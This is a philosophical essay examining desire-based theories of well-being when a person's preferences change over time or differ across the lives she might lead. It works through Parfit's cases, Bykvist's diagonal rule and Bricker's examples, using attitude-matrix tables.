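Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian is a well-known example of someone trying to act on his present values against his future ones. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the young man as having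 ceased to exist and of her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Under the present-preference rule, the young man should bind his later self, and the middle-aged man should try to undo the binding. The rule does not settle which of them his wife should obey. If she follows it herself, she will act on her own present preferences, and whether she sides with the young man will depend on how much her promise means to her.

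The person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The case of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one is different, because addiction clouds his judgement when he begs. Nothing clouds the Russian's judgement in middle age, so his wife can believe that he is unable to release her only if she thinks that he is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise.

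Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe this. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character. When these connections weaken enough, we can naturally speak of a later self. The wife loves the young man she married and regards her cynical husband as someone who came after him. Her promise then resembles one made to a person who has since died, because nobody is left who can release her from it.

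Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the argument has other implications too. If one self cannot release someone from a promise made to another self, then presumably one self cannot make commitments for another either. The young man may then give away only land that he himself will own, not land that will belong to his middle-aged successor. The wife has also aged some twenty years, and if her connections to her earlier self have weakened as much as her husband's have to his, she may no longer be bound by her promise. The husband still has many of his old memories and traits, and she made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him, so he may keep some of his authority to release her. Beck even argues that if losing his ideals counts as a death, she is now a widow, and the document's requirement of a wife's consent no longer applies to her.

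The serious point of the joke about the widow is that people could hardly make long-term commitments if every large change of character produced a new person. Beck's objection about the land depends more on timing than he suggests, because it is strong only if the young man's ideals fade before he inherits. If he inherits while he is still a socialist, he gives away his own property, and his older self is like a child whose father left everything to charity.

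So the case gives limited support to the authority of present values. It makes it plausible that a person can give someone else a reason to resist his later wishes by getting her to promise to do so, but that reason comes from the promise and the wife's loyalty. Without them, the young man's socialism gives him no more authority over his middle-aged self than the older man's cynicism would give the older man over him, if the older man could go back in time and tear up the document.

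### When the present moves

The woman of 30 faces no such struggle over a document, but what she should do under the rule still changes as she ages. At 30 she should buy the boat, and if she could choose again at 70, she should choose the house. Preferences can also change much more quickly. In one of Parfit's examples, a man decides that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg, preferring a moment of agony to long discomfort. When the time comes, he prefers to ease it off hair by hair. His tastes in pain haven't changed, but he cares more about the agony now that it is near.

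A defender can say that there is no contradiction, because "What should I do at 30?" and "What should I do at 70?" are separate questions. The woman's reasons at the two ages can conflict just as hers and her sister's can. This is a good reply if the rule is about choice. It is much less satisfactory if the rule is meant to identify which life is better for her, because she would be left with the two rankings she started with, as she would if well-being were relative to times.

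Even as a rule about choice, judging by the preferences held now can lead people to defeat their own aims. Suppose that at 30, and again at 70, the woman can take a step that advances her aims at that age by 2 points and sets back her aims at the other age by 3. Each step serves her aims at the time, but if she takes both, her aims at each age end up 1 point worse off than if she had taken neither. Foreseeing this does not help her, because taking the step at 30 better serves the aims she has then, whatever she does at 70.

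Parfit admits that the present-aim theory can have this result, and gives his own untidiness as an example. At any moment he achieves more by not tidying up, but the resulting mess means he achieves less over time. He replies that the theory concerns only what to do at each time, and that he does succeed by that standard each time. A self-interest theorist can hardly object, because self-interested people can likewise all end up worse off than if each had been willing to make some sacrifice for the others. But this reply works only against the self-interest theorist, since someone who counts everyone's interests equally at all times can consistently reject both theories.

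Duncan MacIntosh argues that a rational agent's early and later values cannot conflict in certain ways, and that any remaining conflicts cannot justify absurd choices. That would limit the problem in extreme cases, but it would not help the woman much, since neither of her preferences is absurd.

### Growing up

If people should judge a change by the desires they have before it, almost everyone should regard the loss of their childhood desires as a huge error. *The Desire Machine* derives this from the ordinary idea that people maximise expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Someone who wants a thing tends to bring it about, so it becomes less likely if she stops wanting it. Judged by her present desires, losing one of them is therefore usually bad. A child who wants to be an astronaut, for example, should try to go on wanting it.

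The argument is too quick, because growing up can frustrate one of a child's present desires and still satisfy her present desires better overall. Suppose she gives becoming an astronaut a value of 10, and has a 5 per cent chance of managing it if she keeps the desire and a 0.1 per cent chance if she loses it. Losing the desire lowers her expected value by 0.49 points. If she also gives having close friends a value of 3, and growing up with her classmates would raise her chance of having them from 40 to 80 per cent, she gains 1.2 points, so by her own present desires she should grow up. Many childhood wishes are also conditional on still having them later, so losing them does not count against growing up.

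Under the rule, only the child has a reason to resist losing the wish to be an astronaut. The adult judges by the preferences she has now, and by those it was probably good that she lost it, so she does not have to regret anything.

An uncomfortable case remains, in which a seven-year-old wants to go into space more than anything else and could take a pill that would preserve all her desires exactly as they are. She finds adult pleasures dull and does not care about missing them. On the simplest version of the rule, she should take the pill. Fuller information about adult life might not change her mind, so a defender of the rule may have to accept that she has reason to take it and add that her parents, acting on their own present preferences, have reason to stop her.

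Judging by the desires held after the change is not obviously better. *The Desire Machine* argues that this approach would favour acquiring whatever desires are easiest to satisfy and, in the extreme case, using a machine that makes people want everything that already happens.

### Neglecting the person one will become

The most serious objection to the rule is that it permits people to ruin their own futures. Parfit considers a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering in fifty years, which he hardly cares about. If his reasons depend only on his present desires, and he has weighed the facts, he does not seem to be making a mistake.

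Unlike this boy, most people already want their lives to go well later. Followers of Hume, who base a person's reasons on their desires, can explain ordinary prudence by that desire. But they cannot then dismiss other present desires about the future whenever these are inconvenient. Nagel argued that their view endorses obvious irrationality, using the example of a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* replies that the view, correctly understood, can account for both prudence and other conduct motivated by present desires about the future.

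But explaining why people usually care about their future gives no reason to care to someone who does not. On the critical version of the present-aim theory, we could say that everyone is rationally required to care equally about all parts of her life, though she may care more about other things. The boy's indifference would then be as irrational as indifference to future Tuesdays. Parfit suggests this requirement but later gives it up. He comes to think that a person may rationally care less about her distant future if few psychological connections link her to it, and over fifty years these connections can become very weak.

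He makes the criticism a moral one instead. He argues that future selves are like future generations, since they have no vote and cannot defend themselves. It would be wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on someone else, so it is wrong for the boy to impose it on the man he will become. According to *Are Prudential Reasons Just Moral Reasons* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, Julia Markovits argues that people owe their future selves the same sort of respect they owe others, and Alex Worsnip compares the reasons not to let one's own future well-being fall too low with the reasons not to let other people's fall too low.

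This lets a defender keep the rule as an account of rational choice and still condemn the smoker. But then people's present preferences no longer settle what they should do, all things considered. Nearly everyone agrees that a painful early death harms the man the boy will become, but it is less obvious what would harm the woman at 70. Her ratings at 30 imply that the quiet old age deprives her older self of something splendid. If buying the boat wrongs her older self, it must be because her preferences at 70 determine what is good for her at 70.

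## Judging each time by the preferences held at that time

Heathwood gives this authority to her later preferences. In his reply to Brandt, he counts a desire as satisfied only if the person gets what she wants while she wants it, a requirement that philosophers call concurrence. If the woman buys the house, she will have a quiet life while she wants one. If she buys the boat, she will be sailing in old age when she no longer wants to, so her desire at 30 to be sailing at 70 will never be satisfied in this sense.

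Concurrence gives the right answer in both cases that caused trouble for simpler proposals. The man with the birthday can benefit only from easy listening, because he can no longer have rock while wanting it. The man who is about to lose his taste for pushpin is better off with poetry, even if he does not want it yet, because he benefits on each later day when he both wants poetry and gets it.

It is less clear what concurrence implies about now-for-then preferences. A desire at 30 about life at 70 can hardly coincide with its object unless it lasts forty years, and Heathwood admits that he leaves the matter open. He prefers a theory on which a person is well off to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants. On this theory, while the man wanted rock, it was good for him to believe he would get it. Once his tastes have changed, it is good for him to believe that easy listening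 is coming. Playing rock at the party cannot add to the good his old desire did him while he had it.

The drawback of this theory is that a false belief benefits a person as much as a true one. Forrester objects in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* that people could then make themselves better off by deceiving themselves whenever that was easier than getting what they want. He keeps the concurrence requirement and adds that the person must be aware that she has what she wants. His version excludes false beliefs, but it also implies that a success she never hears about does her no good.

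### The diagonal rule

Bykvist builds a similar idea into the attitude matrix. On his diagonal rule, a period of a person's life is good for her if and only if she favours it while she is living it, and bad for her if and only if she disfavours it then. The stronger the attitude, the better or worse the period. In his version of Nagel's case, a young man rates his adventurous youth at 4 and his quiet old age at 1. When he is old, he rates his old age at 2 and his youth at 1. The diagonal cells, which hold his rating of each period while he is living it, are 4 and 2. Both periods are therefore good for him and his youth is the better one, although he ranks his old age higher when he is old.

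He gets this answer at whatever age he asks, but if well-being were relative to times, the answer would depend on when he asked. The rule also works when the cells off the diagonal are empty, because we can still compare how a person felt about each period during that period.

Comparing the 4 with the 2 requires a common scale for attitudes at different ages. The woman can use the rule without such a scale to tell which old age will be better for her at 70, because her −3 and +6 are both attitudes she will have at that age. She will have those attitudes whatever she does. Bykvist deals with choices that would change a person's attitudes by applying the diagonal to alternative lives.

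Desire theories attract many people who think nothing can be good for a person if she feels nothing for it. Peter Railton wrote that any other view would be an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this the resonance constraint, and Bykvist thinks the diagonal rule captures it, because it would be odd to say that a period resonates with someone who feels nothing for it while she lives through it. But the constraint supports only part of the rule. It implies that a period is good for the woman only if she favours it at the time. It does not imply that favouring it is enough, or that her attitudes at other ages cannot make the period better or worse.

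The rule can also overrule a preference a person has in both periods she is comparing. Suppose her ratings are as follows.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in the earlier period | −2 | −4 |
| Judged in the later period | +4 | +2 |

She always prefers the earlier period, but the diagonal cells are −2 and +2, so the rule implies that the later period is better for her. Bykvist accepts this because she disliked her life in the earlier period and likes it in the later one. Someone might object that she would stop favouring the earlier period if she remembered how much she had disliked it. Bykvist replies that her attitude may rest on an ideal, which she can apply to a time when she did not share it.

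He also argues that the opposing principle, that one period is better for a person than another if she prefers it during both, leads to a circular ranking. This happens in a life with three periods and these ratings.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged in period 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Judged in period 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judged in period 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In periods 1 and 2 she prefers period 1 to period 2. In periods 2 and 3 she prefers period 2 to period 3, and in periods 3 and 1 she prefers period 3 to period 1. The principle therefore ranks the periods in a circle, with each better than the next and period 3 better than period 1. The diagonal rule avoids the circle by making the three periods equally good, since each diagonal cell is 2. The circle is a good reason to reject the principle, but not yet a reason to accept the diagonal rule, because adding up each column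 also avoids it, giving every period a total of 6.

### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

A critic of the diagonal could say that sailing at 70 benefits the woman at 30, when she wants it, or at 70, when she gets it. Bradley (2016) considers both suggestions in *Well-Being at a Time*. He thinks a theory of well-being has to cover particular times as well as whole lives, because otherwise we could not use it to answer Ronald Reagan's 1980 question to American voters, whether they were better off than four years earlier.

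If people benefit when an event they desired happens, they can benefit at absurd times. Suppose that Bradley now wants people to visit Mars, and they do so in 2400. On this view, things would be going well for him in 2400, centuries after his death. Even a living person would sound odd if she said her life was going splendidly because she was getting things she no longer cared about.

Donald Bruckner and Dale Dorsey hold that people benefit from a satisfied desire at the times when they have the desire. This respects the resonance constraint, because a person benefits only while she wants the thing in question. Bruckner compares Olivia, who wants all day to work all day, with Paul, who wants all day to submit a paper by six. Both succeed. Olivia seems to benefit in the morning, even though whether she works all day depends partly on the afternoon. Bruckner concludes that Paul benefits in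 the morning too. Bradley replies that in the morning Olivia is already getting what she wants and Paul is not. He adds the example of a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one decades later, which nobody would say gave her a wonderful childhood.

Eden Lin proposes that a person benefits from a satisfied desire at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. On this view the astronaut benefits as an adult, which sounds right. But to avoid the problem about Mars, Lin has to add that the person must still exist at the later time. Bradley finds this addition ad hoc, because if a person can benefit from something she no longer wants, it is unclear why she has to be alive.

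He concludes that a desire theorist should accept a stronger resonance constraint, on which something benefits a person at a time only if it is happening then and she wants it then. This is the concurrence answer to the question about timing, and Bykvist quotes it in support of the diagonal rule.

Bradley thinks a rival view may be just as plausible, on which people also benefit from past events that they now want to have happened. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* defends this view with the case of Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. The paper argues that if she did, this is good for her at 50, even if she never finds out. The argument relies on the principles that a person benefits only while she has the desire, and only once both the desire and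 its object have occurred. Helen meets both conditions at 50, whereas a person who gets something years after she stopped wanting it never meets both at the same time.

The paper acknowledges that not everyone shares the intuition about Helen. For those who do, Bradley's argument is incomplete, because the case of the astronaut's childhood covers only desires for the future.

Dorsey also asks why distance in time should matter when distance in space does not, since desire theorists allow that faraway events can benefit a person. Bradley answers that someone who asks how she is doing now is asking about the present, whereas nobody asks how well off she is here rather than there. That explains why a benefit at a time should depend on what is happening then. But as *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* points out, it does not show that a person cannot benefit at all from something distant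 in time.

Bradley himself raises a problem for concurrence. Suppose you want the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October, but you are stranded in Antarctica and do not know what month it is. Concurrence implies that you benefit now if it is October, but not if it is September or November. Intuitively, the month should make no difference to how you are doing. Bradley suspects that the resonance that matters is enjoyment, so you are doing well if you are enjoying the prospect of their winning. Heathwood would still count this as a view about desire, because he thinks that being pleased about something is the same as wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. But on this view, how well someone is doing depends on her state of mind and no longer on whether she gets what she wants.

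### Attitude, object and satisfaction

The diagonal rule ranks periods without specifying what in them is valuable. Bykvist distinguishes an attitude version of the desire theory from the object and satisfaction versions. On the attitude version, what is good for a person is her favourable attitude, provided its object comes about. The three versions agree about a person who favours a period while living it, because the period then contains her attitude, its object and the combination of the two.

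The three versions give different results when an attitude and its object belong to different times. The attitude version places the value at the time of the attitude, so we find a person's well-being in a period by adding up the row for that period. The object version places the value at the time of the object, so we add up the column. On the satisfaction version, the value belongs to the combination of attitude and object, and neither period contains the whole combination. We therefore count only the diagonal cell, where the attitude and its object fall in the same period.

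Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, works through an example with an adventurous youth and a quiet old age.

| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

The three versions give these results.

| | Well-being in youth | Well-being in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude version (rows) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Object version (columns) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
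| Satisfaction version (diagonal) | 10 | 7 |

All three imply that the person did better in youth, so the example does not help us choose between them. The rows and the columns both total 9, because they contain the same four numbers, while the diagonal totals 17. The diagonal is 8 points higher because it leaves out the young self's dislike of their future old age and the old self's dislike of their past youth.

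To separate the versions, Bykvist constructs lives in which the attitudes cancel out. He directs this one against the attitude version.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in the earlier period | −2 | +2 |
| Judged in the later period | −4 | +4 |

Each row adds up to 0, so the attitude version implies that the person is no better off later on, even though she dislikes her life in the earlier period and likes it in the later one. A similar life raises the same problem for the object version.

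| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in the earlier period | −2 | −4 |
| Judged in the later period | +2 | +4 |

Here each column adds up to 0. In both lives, the diagonal cells rise from −2 to +4, and Bykvist takes it as obvious that the person's life improves.

He could also have argued that the attitude and object versions both violate the principle that how well off someone is at a time depends only on what is going on at that time. He puts little weight on this principle, because it seems to rule out knowledge of the past making a person's life better now. The example of the two lives is better evidence, although it depends on the assumption that a positive and a negative attitude can balance exactly at certain strengths.

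### Better off and better for

Moreno replies that people use "well-being at a time" to mean two different things. She imagines a person who keeps a watch and a ring all her life. When young, the person rates the watch at 10 and the ring at −5, and when old, she rates the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. We can ask how well the two possessions suit her while she is young, which means adding 10 and −5. We can also ask how good the watch is for her over her whole life, which means adding 10 and −3. Both questions are sensible, and their answers do not conflict.

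The ambiguity is harder to notice with periods of a life, because a person has attitudes during a period and also has attitudes to it. Moreno suggests that the row for a period shows how well off the person is during it, and the column shows how good the period is for her; the diagonal cell shows neither.

She can therefore say that each of Bykvist's two lives improves in one sense. In the life whose rows cancel, the person is equally well off throughout, but the later period is better for them because the columns add up to −6 and +6. In the life whose columns cancel, the periods are equally good for the person, who is nevertheless better off in the later one because the rows add up to −6 and +6.

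Many readers will still feel that a person who goes from disliking her life to liking it must be better off, a feeling Moreno attributes to a confusion about attitudes across time. Suppose the person loses the watch in her youth and receives the ring only in old age. Her youthful −5 for the ring might mean that she would dislike having it while she is young. That attitude is hypothetical, since she has no ring then, and she may be happy for her older self to have one. Or the −5 might mean that her young self objects to her older self having the ring, which is the only case in which the two selves disagree.

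If cross-time attitudes are hypothetical, only the diagonal cells concern things that actually happen, so the rule will seem right. Moreno thinks many familiar examples are of this kind. Someone who loves grapes and expects to stop liking them usually doesn't care whether her older self eats them. But if she does object to what her older self will have, her objection is a real attitude to something that will happen, and Moreno sees no reason to leave it out when we ask how well off she is.

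This is a fair warning about the examples. If the woman's +8 means only that she would love to be sailing now, nothing she wants at 30 counts against the quiet old age. But Bykvist's matrix is meant to contain unconditional attitudes to the periods themselves, so Moreno has to claim that people ignore this when they judge the cases.

She supports the claim by imagining what the person with the cancelling rows might think. The young self would think that the hope of a better future made a poor time worth living through, and the old self would think that knowing about past struggles spoiled a good time. But the person experiences hope and regret at the time. The young self would feel the same hope even if the better future never came, whereas on the attitude version, she benefits only if it does come. A defender of the diagonal can accept that hope improves the present. Bykvist similarly says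 that taking pleasure in one's past may make a person better off now because the pleasure occurs now.

Moreno also argues that each question matters for some decisions. Someone who wants to visit a friend when she is worst off, to comfort her, should look at the rows, Moreno says. But in the life with cancelling rows, this method gives no reason to visit in the period the friend dislikes rather than the one she likes, and most people would choose the one she dislikes. Moreno also says that someone deciding whether to create a person with an extra period in her life should look at the column for that period. But the extra period also adds a row, containing the person's attitudes during it to the rest of her life, so the column gives the whole difference only if those attitudes sum to zero.

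Her complaint about ignoring real attitudes is harder to answer, though Bykvist denies only that these attitudes affect how well off a person is at any particular time.

### Desires that count for a life but for no time in it

In one of Bykvist's cases, a writer finishes his major work and immediately falls into a coma, in which he has no attitudes at all. His book then comes out. While conscious, he rated his life at that time at 1 and the later period, when the book would appear, at 2. He gives no ratings during the later period, so the diagonal rule cannot compare the two periods unless having no attitudes counts as being neutral, in which case he was better off before the coma. The object version uses his earlier rating of 2 for the later period and so implies that this period is better for him. Bykvist rejects that verdict, but he thinks it would also be wrong to disregard the writer's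 desire, since completing a lifetime's project should count towards how well the life went.

Forrester would disregard it. In his example, an author under a repressive regime has a friend smuggle a manuscript abroad, where the book succeeds, but the author never finds out. Forrester thinks the author does not benefit, just as Parfit does not benefit when a stranger he has forgotten recovers. He grants that intuition alone cannot settle the matter. If he is right, the writer in the coma gains nothing, and the diagonal rule has nothing to explain. Anyone who agreed with Parfit about the father whose children's lives go badly after his death will probably side with Bykvist.

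In another case, which Bykvist takes from Dennis McKerlie, an artist has everything but is too depressed to value her life. When she is older, she appreciates what she achieved. She rated the earlier years at −1 while living them and now rates them at +1. On the object version, the two ratings cancel, so her later appreciation makes the earlier years less bad for her. The diagonal rule leaves those years at −1, which seems right because nothing she feels now can have made the depression easier to live through. Bykvist nevertheless thinks that her later appreciation of her achievements should count in her favour somewhere.

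It could count in her later years, as Helen's past singing does at 50, according to the view defended in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*. That view does not help with the writer's case, because he has no desires when his book appears.

Bykvist's solution is to count cross-time attitudes towards a whole life but not towards any one time in it. He thinks a theory without them would miss too much of what people want, because people care about the order of events as well as the events themselves. He wants to work hard before he receives gratitude, and he prefers a relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that does the reverse. Such an order spans more than one period. On the satisfaction version, a match between a desire at one time and an event at another can make a life better by improving its overall structure.

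He leaves open whether this good has no location in time or belongs to the two times taken together. Duncan Purves defends the second view by comparing the benefit to a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* objects that part of the class takes place on each day, so part of the benefit should belong to each time. A benefit with no location in time is also strange when the desire and its object both occur at particular times.

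Bradley noticed a further oddity in concurrence. If desires can benefit a person without benefiting her at any time, someone could have an excellent life with no good moments in it. A desire theorist can avoid this by denying that a desire does any good unless the person still has it when its object comes about, but Bykvist cannot do so and still count the book as a benefit to the writer.

Bykvist does not say how much weight cross-time attitudes should have, but he suggests that it may depend on how long the person had the attitude, how she acquired it, how close her psychological connection is to the self living through the period, and how valuable the attitude's object is. Until he fixes the weight, Brandt's difficulty can arise again when we evaluate whole lives. Suppose that the birthday man's old desire for rock had a strength of 20, his present desire for easy listening has a strength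 of 6, and cross-time desires count for half. Then rock adds 10 to his life and easy listening adds 6. If duration increases the weight, his decades of wanting rock widen that gap.

Bykvist could reply that the man wanted rock only if he would still like it, while the writer wanted his book published whatever happened. But then the difference comes from the conditions attached to the two desires, not from their position in the matrix.

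The weight can also affect which choice is better for the woman. Suppose we have a common scale, multiply her cross-time attitudes by a weight *w*, and add them to the diagonal ones. Her attitudes to her old age then contribute −3 + 8*w* to the value of her life if she buys the boat, and 6 + 2*w* if she buys the house. The boat is better only if *w* is greater than 1.5, which would mean giving more weight to what she wanted forty years earlier than to what she wants at the time. If she had rated the active old age at +20 when she was 30, the boat would be better at any weight above 0.5.

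## When the choice decides which preferences will exist

These calculations all assume that the woman will have the same attitudes at 70 whichever old age she chooses. In many large decisions, however, what a person will want depends on which option she takes.

Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. In his other case, a man is deciding whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own marriage falls short of them, and prefer being single. If he stays single, he will have less exacting standards and prefer being married.

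Advice to follow their future preferences helps neither of them. The philosopher learns only that she should go to Oxford if she is going to Oxford, and to Sweden if she is going to Sweden. The man cannot follow the advice, since he will prefer the alternative whatever he does. Bricker had already pointed out the circularity in 1980. People partly create their preferences by acting, so a theory cannot just tell them to do whatever best satisfies those preferences.

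Both cases fit the attitude matrix for possible lives, and Bykvist uses ratings like these for cases of the two kinds.

| The philosopher's ratings | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| If she goes to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she goes to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

| The man's ratings | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

Each rating covers a whole life, and Bykvist assumes that a person holds the same attitudes throughout whichever life they lead. This excludes conflicts between preferences at different times, but it also means there are no preferences from before the choice to go by. A real philosopher would have some preference on the day the offer arrived, and under the present-preference rule she could follow it. But she might slightly prefer Oxford that day even if she would be indifferent to her life there and delighted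 with her life in Sweden. In that case, her preference that day is a poor guide to which life would be better for her.

### Two principles that contradict each other

Desire theorists want a person's attitudes to determine both whether a life is good for her and whether it is better for her than another life. Bykvist argues that the most natural principles for answering these two questions are inconsistent with each other if her attitudes can differ between lives.

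- *World-Bound Well-Being*: a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
- *Dominance*: if a person would prefer life A to life B whichever of the two she led, then A is better for her than B.

Dominance looks modest because it applies only when someone would rank two lives the same way whichever one they led. It doesn't apply to the philosopher or the man, whose preferences reverse. The following matrix shows a case where it does apply.

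| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings if she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Her ratings if she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction takes five steps.

1. In life 1 she rates life 1 at 0. She does not favour it, so by World-Bound Well-Being it is not good for her.
2. In life 2 she rates life 2 at 6. She favours it, so it is good for her.
3. She cannot be better off in a life that is not good for her than in one that is, so life 1 is not better for her than life 2.
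4. She prefers life 1 to life 2 in life 1, by 0 to −2, and also in life 2, by 8 to 6. By Dominance, life 1 is better for her than life 2.
5. Life 1 is therefore both better and not better for her than life 2.

The proof compares the sizes of ratings only within a row, and otherwise depends only on whether a rating is positive. So it holds even if we can't measure her attitudes in one life against her attitudes in the other.

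Economists, who mostly work with comparisons between options, would probably drop World-Bound Well-Being and keep Dominance. Bykvist replies that comparisons leave out too much. Suppose a person would rate both lives at −20 if she led life 1, and both at +20 if she led life 2. She is indifferent between them either way, so anyone who looks only at her comparisons has to call the lives equally good for her, even though she would detest life 1 if she led it and love life 2 if she led that instead.

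Dominance also leads to a circle, as its counterpart for periods within a life did. Suppose a person could lead any of three lives and would rank them as follows:

| | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| If she leads life 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

She prefers life 1 to life 2 whichever of the two she leads, so by Dominance life 1 is better for her than life 2. For the same reason, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. The resulting ranking is circular, even though her own ranking in each life is not. Whichever life she picks, another is better, so she cannot use the principle to decide what to do.

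A defender could weaken Dominance so that it applies only when the person would have the same preference in every life open to her. That breaks the circle, because in life 3 she prefers life 2 to life 1, and the other pairs fail the new condition in the same way. But the weaker principle still leads to the contradiction whenever life 1 and life 2 are the only lives available.

### When the verdict depends on the choice

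Making value relative to lives formally removes the contradiction. Relative to her attitudes in life 1, neither life is good for her, and relative to her attitudes in life 2, both are. Life 1 is better relative to both sets of attitudes. These statements are consistent, but they only restate her ratings, as happened when well-being was made relative to times. If she concludes that life 1 is better because it is better relative to both sets, she is relying on Dominance again.

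A more substantial proposal is to go by the preferences the person actually has. If the philosopher moves to Oxford, her actual preferences favour Oxford, so the Oxford life is better for her. If she moves to Sweden, the fiddler's life is better for her.

Bykvist raises two objections. One is that a life could then be better for someone even though it would not be better for him if he led it. If the man marries, his actual preferences imply that the single life is better for him, but if he had led the single life, it would not have been better. The other is that the philosopher would have to know which option she was going to take before she could find out which is right. But once she believes she will go to Oxford, she has nothing left to deliberate about.

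She might instead look for an option that would still be best after she had taken it. This test helps neither of them, because the philosopher has two such options and the man has none.

One of Bricker's examples is even worse for the proposal. A man can take a pill that will make him the willing slave of a wicked master. He will be miserable, but the pill will give him a bias toward the actual, so that he always prefers what happens to anything else that could have happened. Suppose he would rate his life as a slave at −10 and the life he gave up at −20. Without the pill, he would rate his free life at +5. He did well to take the pill if we judge by the preferences he ends up with. Bricker adds that a race of people born with this bias could never be imprudent, whatever they did to themselves.

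We can keep the verdict from shifting by stipulating that "actual" always refers to the preferences people have in the real world, even when we evaluate lives they might have led. If the philosopher in fact went to Oxford, we would judge her possible life as a fiddler by an Oxford philosopher's tastes. But this gives up one of the main attractions of a desire theory, that it adapts to the character of the person living the life. It also leaves us unable to compare two possible lives for a child who was never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences. And it does not help someone who has yet to choose, because she does not know which preferences will be the actual ones.

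### Consulting the people one might have been

If no single self has the authority to decide, perhaps the preferences of all of them should count. In the matrix, this means adding up each column, so that the value of a life depends on how the person would judge it in every life she might lead.

Counting every logically possible attitude can't tell us which life is better, because for any attitude in favour of a life there is a possible attitude of the same strength against it. Counting only the attitudes a person would have in the lives open to her gives odd results too. Suppose she would rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of the two she led. Life 2 is clearly better for her. Now add a third life, in which she would rate life 1 at 50 and life 2 at 5. If we add up the ratings from all three lives, life 1 scores 50 and life 2 scores 45, so life 1 now ranks higher, even though she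 would still prefer life 2 if she led either of them.

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads life 2 | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads life 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 45 |

Life 1 now ranks first because of the opinions she would have in a life she may never lead. Bykvist sees no reason to count those opinions when judging the other two lives if they are no better informed than the opinions she would have in those lives. In the case where she would detest one life and love the other, both columns add up to 0, so the method treats the two lives as equally good.

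Bricker also rejects the same idea. He argues that for every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and that together these people are "a pretty shabby lot". He sees no reason to care what they would think of his life. But he does count the opinions of his past and future selves, because he thinks a person extends through time in a way that she does not extend across possibilities.

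Adding up each row instead would count someone's life as better for her just because she thought well of lives she was not leading. A more natural reason to look along the row is that she may regret not leading one of them.

### The diagonal rule across lives

Bykvist's own solution lets each possible self judge only the life that self would lead. One life is better for a person than another if and only if she would favour the first, while leading it, more than she would favour the second, while leading that one. The rule also covers negative and neutral attitudes, so a life she would be neutral about is better than one she would dislike. Bykvist says in his earlier paper on prudence that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

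The philosopher would rate Oxford at 0 if she lived there and Sweden at 8 if she lived there, so under this rule she should become a fiddler. The man would rate marriage at −2 if he married and single life at 6 if he stayed single, so he should stay single, even though he will then wish he had married. These verdicts stay the same whatever the two of them go on to do. They also don't require a common scale for different selves, because in each case one self favours its life and the other does not. The rule needs such a scale when both selves favour their lives, or both dislike them.

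In the case that produced the contradiction, the diagonal cells are 0 and 6. The rule therefore implies that life 2 is better for the woman, although she would prefer life 1 whichever she led. This is the solution's main drawback, and it is awkward for a theory that is supposed to base a person's good on what she wants. Bykvist returned to the problem in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), where desire-based goodness clashes with the principle that a person must prefer what is better for her. Anyone who follows the diagonal rule has to accept that a well-informed person with coherent preferences may prefer what is worse for her.

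The drawback is tolerable if we look at what each self would have. If she leads life 2, she will like it, though she will rate life 1 even higher, at 8. But she would not have enjoyed life 1 as she imagines, because if she had led it, she would have been indifferent to it.

Bricker reached much the same rule 27 years earlier. In his example, a would-be philosopher can either take his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the country and would go on disliking it as a taxi driver. If he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and would be far more satisfied with his life than if he drove a taxi. Bricker concludes that moving is more prudent. He compares the lives by averaging each self's ratings over time, whereas Bykvist assumes that those ratings never vary.

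The rule also gives the right answer about the slave, because −10 is less than +5. It is less convincing when a pill produces real contentment. Bricker imagines a complacency pill that would make someone completely satisfied with his life, whatever happened. Without the pill he would always find such artificial contentment abhorrent, but with it he would rate his life higher than he ever could otherwise. It looks as if he should take it, for the same reason the philosopher should move to Wyoming.

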